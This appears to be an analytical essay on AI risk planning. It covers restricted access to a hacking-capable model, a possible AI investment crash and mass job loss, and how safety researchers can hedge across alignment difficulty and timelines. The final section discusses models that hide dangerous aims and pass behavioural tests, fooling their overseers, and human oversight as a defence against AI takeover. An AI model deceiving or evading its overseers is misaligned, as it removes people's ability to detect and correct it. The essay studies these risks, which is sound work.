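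OpenAI released Astra widely but gave only a small group of testers full access to its cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI promises in *Path to Astra* that more defenders will get advanced functions later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else gets a model that can review code for security problems but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

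In terms of the earlier calculation, OpenAI set r close to 0 for most uses of Astra and close to 1 for building cyberattacks, which is very different from making everything half available. If attack tools cause much of the misuse danger and matter little for ordinary economic power, withholding them gives the favourable curve, in which a small restriction removes a lot of danger and adds little.

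Vetting users also helps with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that models lack context. A request to find a flaw in a hospital's software looks the same whether it comes from the hospital or an attacker, but a company that has checked who is asking can help the hospital and refuse the attacker. Refusing everyone also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models were refusing requests from many defenders, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of an earlier model.

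Staged access still concentrates power over the capabilities it withholds. OpenAI decides who counts as a defender, and it declined to tell Fortune which organisations were in the first group, so outsiders can't check whether it chose well. The US government, which is in the group, also carries out cyber operations. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the decision too, since Fortune reports that it sees cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue.

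Bostrom suggests making surveillance harder to abuse by requiring several independent parties to give permission before a system can operate, and by showing each decision-maker only the information they need. An outside body could similarly approve the list of organisations with access to attack tools and record how they use them. That would reduce the company's power without giving the tools to the public.

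### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model works only until other people have something equally capable. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the most advanced AI is "at most a few months" ahead of what the public can use. They say open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

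The open-weight gap matters most for restriction. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and cut them off, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The gap for a particular skill, such as hacking, may be longer or shorter than the general one. Theft could close the gap immediately, and Barnett and Scher doubt that AI companies will be able to stop foreign governments from stealing their models.

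If open models matched Astra's hacking ability after a few months, OpenAI's restriction would lose most of its effect around early 2027. Its value would then depend on what defenders had done in the meantime. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim of equipping trusted defenders before attackers can use AI on a large scale.

Suppose defenders with access to a model work at a steady pace and take T months to fix the weaknesses it can find, and the harm attackers do each month is proportional to the weaknesses that remain. If defenders get the model L months before attackers, the total harm falls to (1 − L/T)² times what it would be if both got it on the same day. If the work takes 12 months, a 4-month lead lets defenders finish a third of it before attackers get the model. This reduces the harm by 56%, because those early fixes prevent attacks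 throughout the rest of the period.

If the work takes five years, as it might in hospitals with old equipment and few security staff, the same four months reduce the harm by only 13%. If defenders can't use the model either, the lead only postpones the harm. The same is true of a danger that nobody knows how to defend against, although a delay may still be valuable if researchers use it to look for a defence.

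Keeping the first group small also slows repairs. If a few testers fix weaknesses at half the speed of all defenders together, a 4-month lead achieves only as much as 2 months with all defenders, and the harm falls by 31% instead of 56%. But each organisation added is another place from which an attacker might obtain the tools. OpenAI's decision about when to widen access therefore depends on how quickly the newcomers would fix their systems, how likely they are to leak the tools, and how soon an open model will make the restriction pointless.

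## A collapse of AI investment and mass loss of jobs

The two main economic dangers from AI look like opposites. If AI disappoints, losses among the people who financed it may set off a financial crash, and if it succeeds, it may replace workers faster than they can adapt. Either would be severe, but a country can recover from both, which is not true of an AI takeover. The US economy eventually grew again after the 2008 financial crisis, in which nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes.

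### From borrowed money to a crash

Training and running AI models requires data centres full of expensive chips. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, explains how spending on these data centres could end in a crash. Technology companies used to pay for them mostly out of their own profits, but the planned spending is now too large for that, so the companies are borrowing.

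Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, $8 billion of it borrowed, and gets fewer customers than it expected. If the data centre is now worth $7 billion, the owners have lost all of the $2 billion they invested, and the lenders can recover at most $7 billion of their $8 billion. Lenders with losses like these lend less to everyone, including businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

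AI investment could collapse and many people could lose their jobs even if AI proves useful. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, points out that many data-centre loans fall due within a few years. AI that transforms the economy in ten years would come too late to repay a loan due in three.

Ramzanali distinguishes a bust that mostly hurts the AI industry from a crash that spreads through the whole economy. Two features of the financing make the wider crash more likely. First, the companies own stakes in one another, so financial trouble at one spreads quickly to the others. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among OpenAI's largest investors and also its suppliers, so if OpenAI got into difficulty, they would lose sales and their shares in it would lose value. Second, much of the lending comes from private credit funds, which operate outside the banking system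 and disclose little. These funds invest money from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts, so ordinary savers would bear some of the losses.

Households would spend less as their savings shrank. In *AI and the American Dream*, her testimony to a US Senate committee in June 2026, Myers West estimated that a $1 trillion fall in share values would cut consumer spending by about $35 billion. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. At the same ratio, spending would fall by $700 billion, or a little over 2% of US GDP, though the ratio may not hold for so large a loss.

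### From layoffs to falling demand

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts opinion about AI and work into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar work within about a decade. The "patient" expect change to take several decades, because AI is still unreliable and companies reorganise slowly. The "excited" expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

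People who fear mass job losses assume that AI will become able to do most white-collar tasks, that employers will adopt it quickly, and that too few new jobs will appear. The third assumption is the hardest to judge. If AI lets a law firm do the same work with half the staff, clients would have to buy twice as much legal work for everyone to keep their jobs. Tawil doubts that companies would litigate twice as much if lawyers cost half as much, but the economist David Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and software is almost limitless. Clients who save on legal fees may also spend the money on other things, which would create other jobs, although laid-off lawyers may not be able to do them.

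In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published a fictional memo, dated June 2028, about an economic crisis caused by AI. Fortune (2026) summarised the crisis as 10.2% unemployment, a 38% fall in the S&P 500 share index and a deflationary spiral. In the story, the first layoffs raise profits, and companies spend the money on more AI, which replaces more workers. People without salaries spend less, so businesses lose sales and look for further savings.

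Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes the financial side of the scenario, in which private credit begins to fail and the $13 trillion US mortgage market comes under threat. Mortgages to borrowers with well-paid office jobs become risky when those jobs disappear. Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", and Fortune reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a detailed rebuttal within days.

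### How both could happen together

In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan says the Citrini scenario is probably too pessimistic about the speed of automation. Automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. He thinks the scenario is not pessimistic enough in other ways, because much depends on who profits from AI.

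If a few AI companies dominate, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gains. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI then compete for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. If many companies offer similar AI, prices stay low, and the businesses that use it can cut their own prices, sell more and hire. Rajan thinks current trends point to competition.

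If a few companies dominate AI, a financial crisis could follow. Widespread job losses would put governments under pressure to tax AI companies, regulate their prices or stop protecting their models from copying. Any of these would reduce the profits the companies need to repay their debts. Investors would then lose their money and workers would have lost their jobs, even though AI had worked.

Competition could also leave the lenders unpaid, although Rajan doesn't discuss this. Low prices help the businesses that buy AI, but the companies that borrowed to build the data centres may earn too little to repay their loans.

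A crash can also lead to job losses from AI. Ramzanali notes that companies would keep using AI wherever it saved them money, even if the industry as a whole had overspent. A recession would then push companies to cut staff, and they would already have the tools to replace some of those workers.

| | Investors get their money back | Investors lose heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **AI displaces few workers** | Gradual change | Investment crash |
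| **AI displaces many workers** | Mass job loss | Both |

A collapse of AI investment and mass loss of jobs would rule each other out only if AI either failed completely or made enough money to repay everyone who financed it. Between those extremes, each can make the other more likely.

### The figures in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle increased their combined capital spending, the money they put into lasting assets such as buildings and machines, from $127 billion in 2021 to $379 billion in 2025. Their long-term debt rose by 40% in 2025 alone, from $211 billion to $296 billion. Ramzanali took these figures from the companies' annual reports.

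Spending has kept rising. According to Myers West, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $131 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and they expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. She also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies worldwide would issue more than $500 billion of debt in 2026.

These totals include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out some AI debt. Meta and a private credit firm set up a separate company to borrow for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, so the debt isn't on Meta's books. Ramzanali puts the known total of such debt across the technology industry at $120 billion or more. Capital spending and debt therefore show roughly how much investors could lose, but not whether they will, since companies would spend heavily before either a collapse or a success.

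J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year in revenue to justify the investment they expected. MacCarthy (2025), in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, wrote flatly that this would not happen. He had some reason for confidence at the time, because OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion and Anthropic's was about $4 billion.

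By August 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at over $65 billion a year, according to Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. OpenAI's were running at over $40 billion, according to The Business Times in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Their combined sales are about a sixth of what J.P. Morgan said the whole industry needed. Growth this fast weakens the case that a crash is inevitable, but these figures project recent sales over a full year and don't measure profit.

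The most cited evidence on employment is a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses records from a large US payroll company to compare young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. In November 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% since late 2022, relative to those in less exposed occupations. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap at 19%.

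The 19% figure is a difference between groups, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer beginners, and it is hard to tell why they are doing so. Some technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and others may be cutting back because they expect AI to do more than it can yet. Either could produce a gap even if AI later disappoints. But a gap that kept growing and spread to older workers would be much stronger evidence that AI is replacing workers.

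The US Census Bureau measures AI adoption by asking businesses whether they use it. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Tawil points out that a yes-or-no question can't show how much a business uses AI or for what purpose. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm that has replaced a department with AI.

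Slow adoption of AI gives workers time but is bad for lenders, and fast adoption does the reverse. If companies adopt AI without saving money, that would be a warning of a crash. Myers West cites a survey from June 2026 in which nearly 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected. AI may be doing little, or the companies may have expected too much. None of these measures yet shows whether to expect a crash, mass job losses, or both.

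### The Carnegie and Vanderbilt plans

Tawil looks for policies that make sense whichever of the three camps is right. His first is to collect better data. He wants the US Department of Labor to work with AI developers and payroll companies so that officials can see how much businesses use AI and how pay and hiring change in the same occupations. Researchers should also decide in advance what changes in the data would justify stronger action. He doesn't propose specific thresholds, so these still need to be set.

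He also wants researchers to test wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If a scheme covered half the difference, an analyst who went from $80,000 to $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year for a limited time. Research on workers displaced by trade suggests that wage insurance raises their long-term earnings.

The evidence for retraining is weaker. The benefits of one large US programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical courses have worked better than courses in sales or service, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Tawil therefore suggests piloting short courses and on-the-job training.

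Tawil's three camps disagree about work, and none mainly predicts a financial crash. Ramzanali starts from such a crash. He argues that Congress rushed its reforms after 2008 and should debate the next set before it needs them. He would make companies disclose who finances data centres, stop them from keeping that debt off their books, and ban suppliers from investing in their own customers if this helps cause a crash. He would also force companies that make AI models to give up their data centres and chip businesses. After a crash, governments could buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and let researchers use them.

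For workers, Ramzanali proposes raising unemployment benefits, paying them for longer and extending them to gig workers. He would also end work requirements for food aid, Medicaid and other programmes. States can currently ask to waive some of these requirements where local unemployment is high, but an AI crash might hit particular occupations across the whole country. He also suggests a "Digital WPA", named after the job-creation programme of the 1930s, to employ people such as software developers on government projects.

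| Measure | After an investment crash | If AI displaces many workers |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use, pay and hiring | Gives some warning that businesses are buying too little AI | Shows which occupations are shrinking |
| Wider unemployment insurance | Supports people until companies hire again | Supports people while they look for different work |
| Wage insurance | Helps people who return on lower pay | Helps people who have to change occupation |
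| Digital WPA | Uses skills that employers will want again | Provides income, but AI may do the work more cheaply |
| Retraining | Less useful if the old jobs return | Useful if the new skills last |
| Disclosure of data-centre debt | Exposes risky lending, if it starts early enough | Little effect |
| Buying bankrupt data centres | Provides cheap computing for research | No use without a crash |
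| Taxing AI profits | Little profit to tax | Pays for support |

The first three are shared measures. The Digital WPA is partly shared, but works much better after a crash. Buying data centres is an insurance measure because it helps only in one severe outcome. MacCarthy proposes another measure for a crash, which is to make data-centre operators post bonds covering the cost of the power plants and grid connections built for them. Other electricity customers then wouldn't have to pay if the operators went bankrupt.

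Some measures that help with one danger could worsen the other. A tax on AI profits could pay for help to displaced workers, but it could also leave AI companies unable to repay their lenders, as Rajan fears. If a crash and mass job losses happen together, the profits may disappear just when the government is counting on them. MacCarthy also wants governments to start supporting practical uses of AI before a crash, which might reduce the damage but could speed up the replacement of workers.

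A measure that helps in both an AI investment crash and mass job loss can be worth funding even when neither risk would justify it alone. Suppose a better unemployment insurance system costs 1 to set up and prevents a loss of 10 in either outcome. It is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 10%. If a crash and mass job loss each have an 8% chance, a measure with the same cost and benefit that worked against only one of them would not be worth having. The insurance system would be, because the chance of at least one outcome is about 15% if they are independent. If they tend to happen together, with a 5% chance of both, that figure falls to 11%.

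### Does planning for job loss feed the bubble?

Scherer thinks that even this kind of planning can do harm. When politicians prepare for AI to replace tens of millions of workers, they endorse the belief driving the investment and help inflate the bubble. His example is a report Senator Bernie Sanders released, which warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs. Sanders's staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions. Scherer thinks that the real threat to jobs is a crash, and that politicians should openly reject the industry's claims.

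If Scherer is right, planning for mass automation is itself a conflicting measure, but the size of the effect is unclear. Investors have revenue figures and the companies' own forecasts, so they probably learn little from a pilot of wage insurance. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the Citrini memo, which told a story about job losses, may have been partly responsible for that week's fall in share prices. This is only one episode, but Scherer's argument predicts the opposite.

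Scherer also seems overconfident that mass automation won't happen. He relies partly on a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, but AI tools have changed a great deal since. His objection is strongest against plans that make sense only if AI succeeds quickly, such as public subsidies for data centres.

An office worker who loses her job can claim unemployment insurance whether AI replaced her, her employer ran out of credit, or her employer used AI as an excuse. Officials don't have to determine the cause, which Rajan thinks they would find very difficult. A government can therefore improve unemployment insurance without endorsing any forecast about AI. This is a good answer to Scherer on income support, but it doesn't apply to every programme that politicians describe as preparation for AI.

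Income support is also a better remedy for a crash than for job losses caused by AI. After a crash, most people need help until companies start hiring again, but workers displaced by AI may need it for much longer because their old jobs won't return. During the Covid-19 pandemic, expanded US unemployment benefits cost $120 billion a month at their peak. A full year at that rate would cost about 4.5% of today's GDP, which a government might borrow once but would struggle to pay every year.

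Long-lasting benefits could also slow the creation of new jobs. Rajan warns that if benefits are too generous, employers will have to offer higher wages to attract people and will hire fewer of them. Ramzanali cites research that found pandemic benefits had little effect on people's willingness to work, but people knew those benefits were temporary. That evidence supports generous help after a crash more than it supports permanent help for displaced workers. Wage insurance may be better for displaced workers because it pays them to take a new job.

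## Safety work when alignment may be easy or hard and time short or long

Planners can also face uncertainty about a single danger. People who want to prevent an AI takeover don't know how hard alignment will be or how soon AI systems will be capable of taking over. If alignment is easy, most of the remaining work is applying known methods carefully. If it is hard and dangerous systems are three years away, those methods will fail and researchers may not have time to find better ones.

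### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) how it planned to divide its research when it didn't know how hard alignment would be.

In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely sufficient to align advanced AI. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. The main dangers would then be misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In intermediate scenarios, advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system far more capable than people or choose its values, so nobody should build one.

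Anthropic wanted to develop better ways of making AI safe and better ways of finding out how safe it is. It expected both to be useful in every scenario, but for different reasons:

| Scenario | Better ways of making AI safe | Better ways of measuring safety |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train useful systems | Show that those systems are safe |
| Intermediate | May prevent a catastrophe | Check that the remaining risk is low |
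| Pessimistic | Keep failing, which suggests that the problem is insoluble | Give others convincing evidence that they should stop |

Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach, but it aims its work mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expects research to make the most difference. Suppose the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios have probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and some research would cut the chance of catastrophe in them by 0.1, 2 and 0.1 percentage points respectively. The intermediate scenario would then account for more than two-thirds of the expected benefit, despite being the least likely.

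It is hard to tell which scenario is real because the most pessimistic ones might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test might be safe, or it might be hiding its aims. Suppose a planner sees a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims. If safe models pass a behavioural test 95% of the time and deceptive ones pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 19%. If researchers could instead test the model's internal workings, and only 30% of deceptive models passed while safe ones still passed 95% of the time, a pass would lower it to 7%. Anthropic therefore made a "big, risky bet" on interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs.

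Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Another is that their behaviour might change suddenly as they become more capable, so good results today are only weak evidence against a pessimistic scenario later.

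Anthropic's approach also carries a risk that is easier to justify in some scenarios than in others. The company argues that safety researchers need the most capable models because some dangers may appear only in those, but it admits that building them could speed up the development of dangerous technology. The research might justify that risk in an intermediate scenario by solving the alignment problem, but in a pessimistic scenario it can only produce a warning.

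### What Anthropic would do if alignment were impossible

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how the company manages catastrophic risks, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

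Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still commits the company to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. But it may continue once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safety measures are weaker than theirs.

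In a pessimistic scenario, nobody could make a sound argument that the risk was contained. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would apply only if it accepted a mistaken argument from them. Its promise to delay while in the lead would apply, but a six-month lead would mean a delay of about six months, after which Anthropic would be free to continue with the problem still unsolved.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 14.3%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 9.8%. The pause would make things worse only if it raised the risk from each of the other two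 above 7.4%. This could happen if the company that stopped had been developing safety methods for the others or pushing them to be careful. But the argument is weaker in a pessimistic scenario, where no safety method works well enough to share.

Anthropic's 2023 plan for a pessimistic scenario was to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous development together. The plan never required Anthropic to stop alone, but a warning that nobody can control AI systems may be less persuasive from a company still building them.

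Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on, which makes future coordination between AI companies and governments harder. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by the person who led the policy's rewrite, replies in part that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause when the policy doesn't require it. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This shows that it will sometimes accept a delay. But a company that pauses general release can still train more capable models and use them internally, and in a pessimistic scenario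 it would have to stop developing them.

### Four ways humanity might survive

Humanity could avoid destruction by AI without solving alignment. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years.

| Survival story | What has to happen | Main obstacle | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never finds a way to make AI extremely powerful | AI has improved fast, with a lot of money and talent behind it | Preventing lesser harms, such as misinformation |
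| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and people may compete for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems as partners |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fallible people and equipment must work almost perfectly | Monitoring and ways to shut systems down |

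Any one of these would be enough, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%.

Each layer of protection's chance of working has to be estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed, because one cause can defeat several layers. An AI system that fooled the people trying to align it may also fool the people overseeing it. If this reduced oversight's chance of working from 50% to 10% in the first example, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%.

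Spreading effort is harder to justify across layers of protection than across two irreversible catastrophes. Humanity had to escape both catastrophes, so the planner multiplied the chances of survival. With layers, disaster happens only if all of them fail, so the planner multiplies the chances of failure. Suppose two independent layers each have a 50% chance of failing, for a total risk of 25%. If a budget can remove 20 percentage points of failure in total, spending it all on one layer lowers the risk to 30% × 50% = 15%, while splitting it equally lowers the risk to 40% × 40% = 16%.

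Even with the diminishing returns that favoured covering both catastrophes, splitting effort between both layers is no better than putting it all into one. If x units of effort multiply a layer's chance of failure by e^(−x), 2 units reduce the total risk from 25% to 3.4% however the planner divides them between the layers.

Not knowing which layer will respond is a better reason to spread effort across layers. Suppose effort on each layer has an independent 50% chance of achieving nothing. Putting 2 units into one layer then leaves an average risk of 14.2%, while putting 1 unit into each leaves 11.7%. The split does better because it is less likely to waste the whole budget. This supports a portfolio like Anthropic's, but only if the approaches don't all fail for the same reason.

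Some kinds of safety work also conflict with each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should consider "accident leveraging", or making it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They also think these people may have reason to favor holding companies liable after accidents over licensing models in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents.

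They don't claim that people should let any particular accident happen. Preventing it avoids the direct harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. An accident could also start a race between countries instead of leading to a ban, as the terrorist attack does in Barak's scenario. It is safer to prepare by drafting a treaty that governments can adopt quickly after an accident, because this doesn't require weakening any protection.

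Alignment and oversight can conflict too. Extending rights to AI systems and treating them as partners might make peaceful coexistence more likely, but it could also make it harder to monitor them closely and shut them down at the first sign of danger, which would give a hostile AI more room to act. Heavy control, however, might provoke conflict with an AI that would otherwise have cooperated.

The doubts about oversight depend heavily on the time span. If overseers keep the risk of destruction to 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 97% chance of surviving 30 years but only about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000. People planning for the next few decades can therefore value oversight highly without expecting it to last for millennia, especially if it gives them time to find something more durable.

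### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue more generally that safety work can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

The same argument applied to AI has four premises:

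1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something they expect to make things worse.

A serious failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The second and third premises concern what people should expect on average, so a few exceptions don't refute them. The argument also doesn't apply to many ordinary safety measures, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because those measures don't help create more dangerous instruments.

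The first premise is the most obvious to reject, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than causing damage. Even if AI helps improve the safeguards, the danger could briefly outpace them, perhaps for long enough to cause a disaster. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but the argument needs near certainty. Suppose a safety measure has some chance of permanently preventing serious failure, but otherwise makes the first failure ten times as deadly. It would still save lives on average if that chance were above 90%.

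Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure happens, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral drug for a virus released by AI. But they doubt that such measures could contain a final catastrophe, and warn that some would also delay failure or encourage developers to build more powerful systems. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could also grab them to slow her fall.

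The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that people should save the village, but answer that nobody can be sure later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one.

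That answer makes the objection depend on early failures changing what people do, as accident leveraging also does. This assumption is easy to miss in the climber example, because a fall from four feet probably ends the climb. An AI failure that kills 10,000 people may not end AI development. If development continues and the larger failure happens anyway, leaving out the safety measure only adds 10,000 deaths.

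The objection is most useful for judging particular kinds of safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI systems more commercially valuable as well as better behaved, and Anthropic acknowledges a debate over whether it counted as safety research. It looks more like work that helps developers keep going than a test that gives them a reason to stop. But if alignment is moderately hard, later methods that prevent a catastrophe may build on it.

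### Short and long projects

How much time remains also affects which research is worth starting. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

| Source of forecast | Estimated arrival |
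|---|---|
| Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies | One to four years from early 2026 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, for machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| The same survey, for full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions, and rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. But people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree. The researchers also answered the survey in 2023, which is a long time ago for this subject. Their median answer of 2047 was already 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before.

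A safety team also has to ask when the danger it works on will arrive, which may be before AGI. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking while forecasters still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive.

Suppose a five-year project yields 1 unit of benefit if the danger comes after the project ends and nothing if it comes sooner, while a one-year project yields 0.5 units in either case. If the chance that the danger comes sooner is e, the five-year project yields 1 − e units on average, so the one-year project is better when e is above 50%. A team starting at the end of 2026 should therefore choose the five-year project if its median forecast for the danger is later than 2031, and the one-year project if it accepts the company leaders' forecasts.

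With constant returns, the whole team should work on the better project, though different teams can still specialise in short and long ones.

The 50% boundary depends on the details of the two projects. A team that finishes the short project still has four years left if the danger comes late. If it could gain another 0.3 units in that time, the long project would be better only when e was below 29%. Alternatively, the long project might produce 0.2 units of useful results in its first year, which the team would keep even if the danger came early. The long project would then be better whenever e was below 62.5%, assuming no follow-up to the short one. Researchers can therefore make a long project less risky by planning for useful results along the way.

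The example also assumes that a unit of benefit is worth the same whenever the danger arrives. In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems with unknown difficulty, extra work is worth less when other people will do a lot of work before the answer is needed. Suppose the field will have done 100 units of work if the danger comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. An extra unit is then ten times as valuable in the early case, and the short project is better whenever e is above 1/11, or about 9%. So a team that expects decades of further research might still reasonably work on something that could be ready next year.

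This reasoning fails if the problem can't be solved in the time available. If a solution would take at least 300 units of research and the field can do only 100 if AI arrives early, adding a little research won't help, but gaining time might. Anthropic's 2023 plan includes a "near-pessimistic" scenario in which people halt AI progress while safety research continues. A halt long enough for the field to do the other 200 units could make a solution possible, so working toward a halt could be worth more than another research project.

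Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several timelines and deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Their examples include AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. The team in the example could begin the long project and switch to the short one if it saw one of these signs. But the short project takes a year, so a warning six months before the danger would come too late.

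### Planning for the futures where work can matter

Some people who expect AI to end in disaster plan for the futures in which it doesn't. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026), an essay by a former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends pursuing whatever good is achievable, even if only in a minority of futures. It compares this to carrying an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of rain, which makes the less likely outcome better without affecting the weather.

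The essayist and his spouse sold their OpenAI shares partly because he thought that if they were still alive in 2040 to enjoy the money, the shares would probably have become worthless. But in Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, people survive because alignment is easy, and AI companies could be extremely valuable. Someone who gave those scenarios much weight would be better hedged by keeping some shares.

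When comparing options, a planner can ignore futures in which the choice makes no difference, because those futures add the same amount to each option. The planner still has to multiply the remaining benefits by their probabilities. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of survival. A project that produces 10 units of benefit if people survive is worth 2 units on average. If survival is worth 1,000 units, work that raises its chance by 1 percentage point is worth 10. The essay allows for both kinds of work, and its author also joined a protest against the AI race.

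Deciding that a future is beyond help is riskier. A technical researcher may be unable to help in a pessimistic scenario, but somebody working on a ban might prevent the disaster. Dropping that scenario from the plan would favour technical research over a ban before anyone had compared them. The opposite mistake is to overestimate what one's work can achieve in a promising future. The essayist once looked into biological risks because he thought he might be able to affect them, although they made up only a few percentage points of his expected future. He found that he could do less than he had hoped.

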